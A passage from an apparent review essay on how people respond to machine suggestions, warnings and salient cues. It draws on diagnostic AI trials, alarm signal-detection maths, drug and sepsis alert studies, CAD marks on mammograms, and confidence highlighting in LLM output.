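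This study handled wrong suggestions unusually well by also running the software unseen during the unassisted consultations, which let the researchers count how often doctors reached its wrong diagnosis by themselves. When the software was wrong, doctors made the same wrong diagnosis in 38.8% of cases without seeing its suggestions and in 55.8% when they could see them. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Still, the 38.8% rate means that much of what looks like deference to a machine may be people making the same mistake independently.

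People disagree about whether they want such proposals. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees and found them divided over whether AI should take the initiative. Buçinca and colleagues also cite evidence that unrequested advice can provoke resistance when it contradicts what a person already thinks.

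### Planted errors in newer models' advice

Advice from a language model comes in fluent prose, which may make errors harder to notice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

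Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored an average of 14 percentage points lower across all six cases, after adjustment. If the three sound recommendations worked equally well for both groups, the loss on the flawed ones was about 28 points. Scores were lower even though the doctors were free to decline the recommendations and had learned to be critical.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of them with serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a rating and a coloured light based on the average judgement of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher.

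This approach tells the person *which* advice to doubt. They need to know this because general suspicion lowers their score whenever the advice is right. We can't tell from the trial how much of the gain came from the ratings and how much from the accuracy figure. Other models may also spot planted errors more easily than a model's natural mistakes, which several models may share.

The value of a machine's advice depends partly on who receives it and how they use it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and biased answers greatly reduced the benefit. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study in which 77 people used a model that gave them planted misinformation. Those who relied on it most tended not to read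 the task properly and to paste in whole paragraphs, and they accepted false information even after hesitating.

The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable than those in these trials and probably make fewer mistakes. That makes their advice more valuable, but it also gives people fewer chances to practise catching errors.

### A trial in which suggestions helped

Suggestions can work very well when finding an answer takes much longer than checking it. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025) tested an AI agent for administrators who set the rules on who may log in to a company's systems and under what conditions. All three authors work for Microsoft, which makes the agent.

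They recruited 162 administrators through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and randomly gave about half of them access to the agent's suggestions. Everyone did the same four tasks in a simulated company:

- finding two overlapping rules to merge
- identifying which standard security rules were missing
- planning the gradual introduction of a new rule
- adding new users to the right rules

Administrators with the agent were 48% more accurate and took an estimated 43% less time than those without it would have needed to reach the same accuracy. The largest improvement was in finding missing rules, where the average score rose from 0.15 to 0.46 out of 1. Finding them is tedious because it means comparing a long list with everything already in place, but an administrator can quickly check a single rule that the agent flags as missing.

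Both groups could use web searches and other AI tools, so the gains are in addition to any benefit from those. But Bono and colleagues did not report how the agent would have scored alone, so it is unclear whether the administrators improved on its suggestions or just copied them. They also did not measure overreliance. They graded the merging task with the same method that Microsoft uses to evaluate the agent, which may favour answers that resemble the agent's.

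### Rejecting good advice after seeing an error

People can also trust a machine too little. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with nearly 2,400 people. In the first, participants used business students' applications to predict how well they had done. A statistical model predicted more accurately from the same information. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next ten predictions or their own.

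Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. They compare this to a driver who dismisses their own wrong turn but stops trusting a navigation system that makes one. Participants who had watched the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it do better than a person.

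Different circumstances may explain why this seems to contradict the mammography experiment. Dratsch's radiologists first received ten correct suggestions. Dietvorst's participants saw the model's errors next to the true results, and had to accept or reject the model for all ten predictions at once. In both experiments people responded to the machine's general reputation, which is little help in deciding whether a particular suggestion is right.

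People are sometimes right to lose trust in a machine after it makes an error, as were the trivia teams that gained points by muting AI teammates. Losing trust leads to worse results only if the machine, errors included, is still better than the alternative.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its predictions, even slightly. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with 280 people who predicted how many bicycles a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour. Participants who could adjust the model's prediction by up to 50 bicycles were more willing to use it than those who could not adjust it. Charts showing how the model worked had no significant effect on participants' willingness to use it.

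In this experiment, 68 people did better than the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions. Small adjustments let some people improve on good advice, and the limit of 50 on adjustments kept others from making it much worse.

People's opinion of an adviser is a poor guide to its influence. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people discuss a charitable donation with an AI chatbot or another person before deciding. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing, and also more sycophantic. Their donations did not differ from those of people who had received no advice.

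### Letting the user direct the advice

In all these designs, the designer decides when the advice appears and what form it takes. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, proposes that tools for reasoning should be "directable", meaning that the user decides where, when and how AI contributes. A doctor might ask for evidence against her favoured diagnosis, or for a comparison of two treatments, without ever asking which one to choose.

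Koon objects to what he calls the "recommend and defend" approach, in which the AI gives a conclusion and then explains it. The explanation covers how the AI reached its answer, which may not help the person reach their own. He wants tools to contribute before there is a conclusion. He expects people who direct the process to fit it to their circumstances, explore what worries them and have fewer regrets.

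His paper contains no experiment. In the nearest test, one version of Buçinca and colleagues' software showed its suggestion only on request. This version helped people catch errors about as well as the other two ways of making them think, but people could choose only *when* to see the advice, which was still a finished answer.

A clear weakness of user control is that people ask for help when they feel unsure, and Fügener and colleagues' delegation experiments showed that this feeling is a poor guide on hard cases. A doctor who is confident in a wrong diagnosis has no reason to ask for evidence against it, so a directable tool would still need some way to offer that evidence unprompted when the stakes are high.

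## Warnings and alerts

A warning is a signal that a harmful state exists or is likely, meant to get the receiver to act. The receiver can choose not to act on it, as with a suggestion. But a warning system also directs people when it is silent, because they take the silence to mean that they can attend to something else.

### Hits, misses and the threshold

A warning system has to give a yes-or-no answer based on ambiguous evidence. A smoke alarm, for instance, detects particles in the air, which can come from a fire or from burnt toast. The designer sets a threshold, and the alarm sounds whenever the reading exceeds it. This can have four results:

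| | Danger | No danger |
|---|---|---|
| The system warns | Hit | False alarm |
| The system is silent | Miss | Correct silence |

Lowering the threshold produces fewer misses and more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Signal detection theory separates the choice of threshold from the quality of the detector. In *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, Meyer and Kuchar (2020) use the theory's measure of quality, d′, which is the distance in standard deviations between the average reading in dangerous cases and the average reading in safe ones.

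Suppose an alarm sounds in 95% of dangerous cases and 5% of safe ones. If the readings in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, d′ is about 3.3, which is good. But a designer who wants to catch 99% of dangerous cases with the same detector has to accept false alarms in about 17% of safe ones. Only a better detector could reduce both missed dangers and false alarms.

### Why most alarms can be false

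When danger is rare, even a good alarm gives mostly false warnings. The table shows how the alarm with the 95% hit rate and 5% false-alarm rate would perform in 100,000 cases.

| | Danger in 1 case in 100 | Danger in 1 case in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases | 1,000 | 100 |
| Real alarms | 950 | 95 |
| False alarms | 4,950 | 4,995 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 16% | 2% |

False alarms outnumber real ones because the 5% false-alarm rate applies to safe cases, which are far more common than dangerous ones. If 1 case in 100 is dangerous, lowering the threshold to catch 99% of dangers would catch 40 more but add about 11,600 false alarms. Only about 6% of alarms would then be real.

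The alarm is much more trustworthy when it stays silent. At the original threshold, with danger in 1 case in 100, danger is present in only about 1 in 1,900 of the cases where the alarm stays silent.

### When an alarm is worth answering

Whether to respond to an alarm depends on how likely it is to be real and how much each mistake costs. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, C the cost of a needless response, and M the cost of a miss, meaning the harm that a response would have prevented. Responding is worthwhile if the expected harm from ignoring the alarm is greater than the expected waste from answering it:

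p × M > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (C + M)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a needless response, people should respond to any alarm with more than a 5% chance of being real. They should respond to an alarm that is real 16% of the time and ignore one that is real 2% of the time. Someone who ignores nearly every alarm may therefore be acting sensibly. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1% and they should respond to both.

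The rule assumes that a response prevents the harm and that answering one alarm does not delay anything more important. The second assumption often fails on a busy ward. Each false alarm takes a nurse away from other patients, so a needless response does more harm as the number of alarms rises.

The same costs should guide the designer. In Meyer and Kuchar's account, the best threshold is

(chance of no danger ÷ chance of danger) × (C ÷ M)

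An alarm's threshold is how many times as likely a reading must be in a dangerous case as in a safe one before the alarm sounds. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a needless response, the best threshold is about 5 when danger occurs in 1 case in 100, and about 53 when it occurs in 1 case in 1,000. Designers should set higher thresholds for rarer dangers, but they often set low ones because they fear missing something critical.

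### Compliance and reliance

Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting when the system signals, and reliance is refraining from acting or from checking while it is silent. Ideally, compliance would depend only on the share of alarms that are real, and reliance only on the share of silences that are safe. False alarms would then reduce compliance, and misses would reduce reliance.

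In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; journal version 2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether people behave this way. They had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 30-second trials, the gauge left its safe range and the students had to press a key. One group had no help. The other three had a spoken alert, and the researchers told them what kind of errors to expect from it.

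| Alert | Real alarms | False alarms | Misses | Average response time after a real alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 seconds |

Misses did not affect compliance: when the miss-prone alert sounded, students responded as quickly as those with a perfect alert. Students whose alert gave many false alarms took about four times as long, probably because they checked the gauge first. Even so, they accepted 35% of the false alarms as real. Accepting a false alarm without a proper check is a form of automation bias.

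False alarms also reduced reliance. The alert that gave them never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the alert was silent. But they tracked the target poorly even before anything had happened in a trial, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Their tracking error averaged 243, compared with 182 for students whose alert missed failures and at most 131 for the other two groups, though the difference between the two faulty alerts could be due to chance. Students with many false alarms were clearly slower and less accurate on the gauge task than those with many misses, and they also did worse than students with no alert.

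Each group had only about eight students. Those with the false-alarm-prone alert heard 72 alerts and those with the miss-prone one heard eight, so the interruptions themselves may have disrupted the tracking. An earlier experiment with simulated drone flights supports the explanation that false alarms draw attention. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, recorded where pilots looked. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms made the pilots look more at the instruments the alarm monitored and less at their other tasks.

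People may notice false alarms more than misses. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler made both errors equally noticeable. Sixty students saw a red light ("threat") or a green one ("no threat"), then looked for the digit 3 in a blurred image. After each image, they learned whether they had been right. Each warning system produced both false alarms and misses.

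Students complied with the red light equally whether the green light was right 75% or 95% of the time. But they relied on the green light when the red light was right 95% of the time and not at all when the red light was right only 75% of the time, although the green light was right 90% of the time in both cases.

Differences in how visible the errors were cannot easily explain this result. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, so any sign of a faulty system makes them check for themselves. Whatever the cause, lowering a threshold to catch more dangers may make people trust the system somewhat less when it gives no alarm, as well as when it gives one.

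### How unreliable an aid can be

In theory, a poor alert should never do harm, because a person can give it little weight. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best that a person and a yes-or-no alert can achieve together. Their approximation is

combined d′ = √(person's d′² + alert's d′² − 0.3 × person's d′ × alert's d′)

For a person with a d′ of 1, an equally good alert raises the combined d′ to about 1.3, and an alert half as good raises it only to about 1.08. An alert twice as good raises it to about 2.06, hardly better than the alert alone. When one is twice as good as the other, the possible gain over the better one is small and easy to lose. If the person trusts a poor alert too much or a good alert too little, the pair can do worse than the better of the two would alone.

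In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon tried to find how reliable an aid must be to be better than no aid. According to *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), they took 35 comparisons from 16 studies, scored each by whether the aid had significantly helped or hurt, and fitted a line relating these scores to the aid's reliability, the share of cases it got right. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

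Rein and colleagues, in a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, repeated the analysis with a partly different set of studies and used effect sizes instead of the scores. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they estimated the crossover at 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. All the harmful effects came from two studies by one research group, including the gauge experiment, and without those studies there would have been no crossover to estimate.

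Reliability is also a misleading measure when danger is rare. An alarm that sounds in 95% of dangerous cases and 5% of safe ones is always 95% reliable, but the share of its alarms that are real could be 16% or 2%, depending on how rare danger is. If danger occurs in 1 case in 100, even an alarm that never sounds is 99% reliable.

Rein and colleagues ran into this problem with software that predicts when two aircraft will come too close. Its reliability was above their confidence interval when they counted a large set of correct silences, and below it when they counted none. The 70% figure is therefore a rough average over mostly simulated tasks, and a hospital or control room should not use it as a standard.

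### Drug alerts that doctors override

Hospital software warns doctors when they prescribe a drug that may interact badly with another. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of these alerts. Doctors and other staff overrode 79.8% of the alerts on average, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

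Doctors may override many alerts because the alerts deserve to be ignored, so a high override rate alone does not show carelessness. Across the studies, the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranges from 3.2% to over 90%. This range probably reflects differences in the alerts and in how the researchers judged them, as well as differences between doctors.

Doctors often have information that an alert leaves out. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 alerts about painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a drug before, but only 4% when the patient had not. Past use doesn't prove that a drug is safe, but it is sensible to consider it.

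Doctors sometimes override an alert without rejecting its advice. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), doctors overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The most common reason they gave was that they would repeat the measurement, and others said they would review the chart or talk to the patient. Some may have intended to follow up, but others may have just picked the quickest way to close the alert.

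Alert fatigue occurs when excessive or irrelevant alerts lead people to dismiss alerts, including ones that matter. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one included a way to measure it. They recommend looking for a significant, lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline. By this measure, a doctor who gradually stops responding to useful alerts would count as fatigued, unlike one who has always ignored a useless alert.

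They also point out that fatigue should affect doctors' responses to all kinds of alerts similarly. If doctors override one kind inappropriately but respond well to the rest, that kind may be badly designed or may understate the danger.

The most important test of these alerts is whether they protect patients, and the evidence so far is discouraging. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found only eight suitable studies, with 43,413 patients in total. Alerts roughly doubled the odds that doctors changed their prescribing, although the estimate was very imprecise. The odds of the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent were 14% lower with alerts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence doesn't rule out a useful benefit from these alerts, but it gives little reason to expect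 a large one.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors can treat it with antibiotics, but delay is dangerous and the early signs are easy to miss, so many hospitals use software that looks for it in patients' records.

A sepsis model made by Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, did poorly when outsiders tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026), it detected 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. By the rule above, such an alert would still be worth answering if missing a case did more than about seven times as much harm as a needless check, which seems likely for sepsis.

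A nurse would have learned much less when the model gave no warning. The published figures imply that about 7% of the stays involved sepsis, and that the chance of sepsis was still about 5% without a warning.

Another system, TREWS, uses machine learning and monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it flagged before they received antibiotics, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The study adjusted this figure but did not randomise response times. Clinicians may have responded faster on well-staffed wards or to patients whose sepsis was easier to recognise, and those patients might have done better anyway.

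Randomised evidence on AI alerts is scarcer. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes a trial at a Thai hospital in which a machine-learning alert raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4% and cut the median wait from 50 to 46 minutes. The alert clearly changed what staff did, but a hospital where most patients already get antibiotics within an hour has little to gain from faster treatment.

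The largest trial, SCREEN (Arabi and colleagues, summarised by Critical Care Reviews), tested a simple rule without machine learning on 60,055 patients at five Saudi hospitals. The software issued an alert if a patient showed at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. Wards began showing the alerts to staff in random order, and the software ran with its alerts hidden until each ward's turn.

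Doctors and nurses each acknowledged more than 70% of the patients' alerts. Among patients who triggered an alert, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours on wards that showed the alerts, compared with 6.8% on wards that did not. Death rates were almost the same, at 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without. But after the researchers adjusted for changes over time and differences between wards, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts.

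The adjustment was necessary because wards gained the alert as the pandemic progressed, and 11.8% of patients with visible alerts had Covid-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. But the benefit appeared only after adjustment, so it depends on how well the statistical model separated the effect of the alert from that of the pandemic. Patients with visible alerts also had higher adjusted odds of starting kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis, and of catching *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can trigger, so more treatment may have harmed some patients.

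Other studies are more favourable but easier to confound, because care was often already improving when alerts were introduced. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. *Digital innovation in healthcare* (2025) used records of 718,000 English hospital patients and found that the odds of death fell at all three hospital groups that introduced sepsis screening tools. After adjustment for existing trends, the fall was significant at only two of them.

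Sepsis alerts therefore seem to speed up treatment, and some probably save lives. A hospital can't tell from a model's accuracy alone whether its alerts will do either. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) found that only 3 of 11 studies of machine-learning alerts had measured what happened to care or patients once the alert was in use.

### Grading warnings by likelihood

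A yes-or-no alarm discards information, because a reading just above the threshold triggers the same alarm as one far above it. A graded warning keeps some of this information by indicating how likely the danger is.

The alarm with the 95% hit rate shows what this could achieve. With danger in 1 case in 100, it produces 5,900 alarms per 100,000 cases, of which 16% are real. Suppose the designer adds a second threshold, high enough that only 80% of dangerous cases exceed it:

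| | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Likely" | 800 | About 710 | 53% |
| "Possible" | 150 | About 4,240 | 3% |

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a needless response, people should answer the "likely" alarms and ignore the "possible" ones. They would miss 150 more dangers but avoid about 4,240 needless responses, and the total harm from misses and needless responses would fall by about a quarter. The designer could reduce the harm as much by raising the single threshold for everyone. But a graded warning also suits people for whom the ratio isn't 19 to 1. A nurse already at the bedside could check a "possible" alarm in seconds, so it would be worth her while to answer it.

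This benefit depends on people using the grades well. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an aid gave a yes-or-no judgement each time, with an estimate of its certainty. The aid was good, with a d′ of 3, but people used it so little that they performed only about as well as the least efficient strategies the researchers modelled. Pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently.

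Grading drug alerts has had mixed results. Some hospitals have reported that doctors accepted more alerts after the software sorted them by severity. But *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, a systematic review, compared several alternatives to the usual pop-up, including grading by risk, and only one, tailoring alerts to the different roles of doctors and pharmacists, appeared to increase acceptance by prescribers. A doctor deciding whether to respond also needs to know how likely the reaction is, since an alert marked "severe" may concern one that almost never happens.

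### Fewer alerts, at better moments

The safest alerts to remove are those that nobody could need. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) gives examples from a hospital's system. One alert, meant for staff admitting a patient, also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the patient's record. Another told doctors to check a patient's list of medicines before the pharmacist had finished preparing it. Fixing such faults reduces false alarms without adding misses.

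Better use of the patient's record can have the same effect. According to *The Impact of Customized Screening Intervals (2024)*, software often checks for drug interactions over a fixed, broad period, so it warns about drugs that the patient takes too far apart to matter. Matching the period to each pair of drugs would improve detection rather than just raise the threshold for a warning. Once a hospital has made such improvements, it can cut alerts further only by accepting more misses. Ray and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous if alert fatigue was never the problem.

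Klein and colleagues also argue that an alarm with a rigid threshold will typically sound too early or too late because it takes no account of context. Their example is an aircraft with ice on one wing. The autopilot can compensate for the uneven lift without alerting the crew, who may learn of the trouble only when the autopilot is near its limits, and then have to take over late and unprepared. An alarm at the first small correction would be no better, since autopilots make small corrections all the time.

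They want the machine to signal when it is having trouble or taking extreme action, before it fails. To do this, it must judge what is unusual in the circumstances, for instance that it has been correcting in the same direction for ten minutes. The frustration alerts in Alibaba's customer service chats also tended to come too late, when the customer was already angry.

### The right person and the right reason

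An alert is more useful to someone who can act on it at once. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, in which the hospital combined a warning flag in the patient's record with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. In the first 28 days, patients spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care. The study did not test the flag and the message separately, so the message may account for only part of the improvement.

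Designers can also state the reason for an alert, such as which two drugs interact and what the reaction would be. Under the response rule, this should help by making false alarms quicker to dismiss. If the explanation lets a doctor dismiss a false alarm in a fifth of the time, a needless response becomes a fifth as bad. If a miss was originally 19 times as bad as a needless response, the minimum probability that justifies responding drops from 5% to about 1%, so even an alarm that is real only 2% of the time becomes worth checking.

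This works only if the explanation is quick to check. A nurse can't verify "high risk of sepsis" on its own, but if the alert adds "breathing rate 28, blood pressure 92", she can see at a glance whether someone typed the wrong number. Neither the drug-alert trials nor the sepsis trials compared the same alert with and without its reason, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Newton and colleagues (2026), who studied alert fatigue in hospitals, recommend matching the remedy to the cause and letting clinicians customise their alerts. A reason would help a doctor who cannot tell which alerts matter, but it would do little for one who has stopped reading alerts because she gets so many.

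## Cues that steer attention or behaviour without an instruction

A salient cue is information made noticeable to shift attention or behaviour without an instruction. Suppose a blood test shows too much potassium. If software displays "dangerous potassium level", it is warning the doctor of likely harm. If it displays "repeat the test", it is suggesting an action. If it only displays the potassium figure in bold, it is giving a cue, and the doctor has to work out why the figure matters and what to do about it.

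Bold type can mislead readers even though, unlike a warning, it makes no explicit claim that could be false. Readers will assume that a figure in bold deserves more attention than the rest, which may be wrong. They may also assume that the figures in plain type are fine, much as people relax when an alarm is silent.

The forms overlap. A box around a shadow on an X-ray is a cue, but it is closer to a warning if the software also scores how likely the shadow is to be cancer.

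### How a mark changes a search

Someone who looks for one object among many usually has to check them one at a time, and on average finds it about halfway through. With n objects, T seconds to check each one, and a seconds to confirm the find and respond, the search takes roughly

time without a mark = a + (n × T) ÷ 2

time with a correct mark = a + T

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, applied this model to people wearing headsets that overlay graphics on their view. Each of the 56 participants searched a room for a particular object among 48, many of them similar. An arrow pointing to the object saved about ten seconds per search, which implies about 0.4 seconds for each object people no longer had to check.

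The arrow saves time because people stop looking elsewhere, so it does harm when it points to the wrong place. In 17% of one group's searches, the target was absent and the cue wrongly indicated a similar object. Participants were supposed to notice and report this. Another kind of cue showed a picture of the target and left people to find it themselves.

| Cue | Accuracy when the cue was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
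|---|---|---|
| Arrow pointing to the object | 89% | 13% |
| Picture of the object | 80% | 43% |

People given no cue were right about 65% of the time. People given the picture were even slower than those with no cue, but they could compare each object with the picture, which probably helped them notice a mismatch. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong arrow took about 41 seconds, while those who followed it took 11 seconds.

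Even so, the arrow was the better cue in this experiment. With one cue in six wrong, overall accuracy works out at about 76% with the arrow and 74% with the picture, and the arrow was much faster. If people had kept following the cues as readily, the picture would have led to higher accuracy once more than about 23% of cues were wrong. In a job where following a wrong cue is worse than being slow, such as deciding whether to fire on a vehicle, the picture would become the better choice at a lower error rate.

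A cue can also be correct but imprecise. In *Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003), people looked for distant hidden targets while monitoring a display. Cues worked better on a helmet-mounted display than on a handheld one, however precisely they gave the target's position, because people didn't have to look down. The helmet display had no such advantage for uncued targets. When it also showed irrelevant information, the clutter made targets harder to detect, and more data made this worse.

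*Head-Up vs. Head-Down*, a 2001 conference paper by Yeh, Wickens and colleagues, reports that detection got slightly worse once a cue was off by more than 7.5 degrees. But imprecision also had a benefit, because people trusted imprecise cues less and spread their attention more widely after the system unexpectedly failed. Warden and colleagues describe another experiment by Yeh's group, in which soldiers used a cue that was right 85% of the time. An arrow in their field of view helped more than a handheld display when it was right, but did more harm when it pointed to something harmless. The arrow also made them more likely to miss dangerous targets that had no cue.

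### Computer marks in medical images

Software that marks possible cancers on medical images presents the same trade-off. Its effect on the share of cancers that readers find is

change = (share of cancers marked × gain on those) − (share left unmarked × loss on those)

In *When and Why Might a Computer-aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?* (2012), Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe asked people without medical training to find targets in images filled with visual noise. For some of them, software marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors. When the marks showed where a target might be, people with marks did better overall than people without them, but missed more of the unmarked targets. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at less of the image. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) also found that people were more likely to misidentify a mass on a mammogram if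 it fell outside the computer's mark.

Marks from an AI system can mislead even experienced mammogram readers. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the English breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms unaided, then read them again six weeks later with marks from a commercial AI system. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. Readers' median detection rate for these cancers fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

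The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in this test, or 35%. With a 32-point loss on those, readers would have to gain about 17 points on the marked cancers to break even. If the AI missed only 10%, a gain of about 4 points would be enough. Readers can therefore do much worse on unmarked cancers and still benefit overall, provided the software seldom misses one.

The marks may not have caused the whole loss, because readers always did the unaided round first. Readers also became better at clearing healthy women whose images the AI had falsely marked, with specificity rising from 21% to 39%. Both changes could have occurred because readers became less willing to recall anyone in the second round. The AI's scores could also explain them, since a low score may reassure a reader who already finds the marked spot suspicious. In an example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader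 performance on mammography*, six of ten readers flagged a healthy woman's mammogram without the AI, but only two did so when the AI marked it with scores of 35 and 10 out of 100.

Eye tracking gives a less consistent picture of how marks change the search:

| Study | Readers and images | Share of the image examined | Time spent looking at the abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gommers and colleagues | 12 radiologists, 150 mammograms | Fell from 11.1% to 9.5% of the breast | Rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds |
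| Matsumoto and colleagues | 3 radiologists, 180 chest X-rays | Rose by 10.5 percentage points of the lungs | Rose by 1.3 seconds |

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, interpret their result as a more efficient search. The area under the curve, which measures how well readers separate cancers from healthy cases (1 is perfect), rose from 0.93 to 0.97, and reading time did not clearly change. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, found that radiologists reached the abnormality 1.3 seconds sooner with marks but took 4.9 seconds longer over the whole image. An earlier study of colon scans, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015), also found that marks drew the eye sooner and lengthened the reading.

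Matsumoto and colleagues analysed eye movements only for abnormalities that the software had marked correctly, and the session with marks always came first. Their accuracy figures for 12 abnormalities that the software left unmarked are more revealing. One radiologist found eight of them in the session without marks but only two in the session with marks. That radiologist had accepted 99% of the correct marks and most of the false ones. The other two radiologists each found slightly more in the session with marks. Three readers are far too few for firm conclusions, but averages may hide large differences in how people use the same marks.

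### Highlighting what to doubt

Marks can also show people where a machine's work may be wrong. A language model writes text or code in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) tested two kinds of highlighting with 30 programmers who used an AI tool to complete code. When the tokens they were most likely to edit were highlighted, programmers finished faster and made more targeted edits, and they preferred this version. The study found no benefit from highlighting the tokens with the lowest probability, compared with no highlights.

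A likely reason is that an improbable token is often correct. A programmer may have given a variable an unusual name, while a very common setting may be wrong for this program. A useful highlight predicts where the person will have work to do, and the model's uncertainty about its next token predicts that poorly.

Highlights can help with prose too. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), people researched products with a language model that sometimes gave wrong information. Colour-coding its answers by confidence made people substantially better at spotting the errors. As with medical images, though, designers should check how many errors people miss in unhighlighted text, because a reader who has learned to check the coloured parts may skim the rest.

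### Machines that act on movement and gaze

People also cue machines, often without meaning to. An automatic door opens when someone comes near. *The Design of Implicit Interactions* (Ju and Leifer, 2008) compares it to a doorman who ignores visitors until they wander within six feet and then flings the door open. The door is designed as if anyone nearby wants to come in, so it also opens for people who are just passing.

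Robots that share control with a person make more elaborate guesses. Suppose someone with limited hand movement steers a robot arm with a joystick towards a table that holds a cup and a bottle. The robot starts with no idea which one the person wants. After each movement it updates its estimate:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this movement if the person wants the cup ÷ chance if they want the bottle)

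If a push to the left is three times as likely from someone who wants the cup, one push raises the robot's estimate for the cup from 50% to 75%, and another raises it to 90%. The robot can then help by combining the person's movement with its own:

actual movement = (1 − α) × person's input + α × robot's movement towards the likely goal

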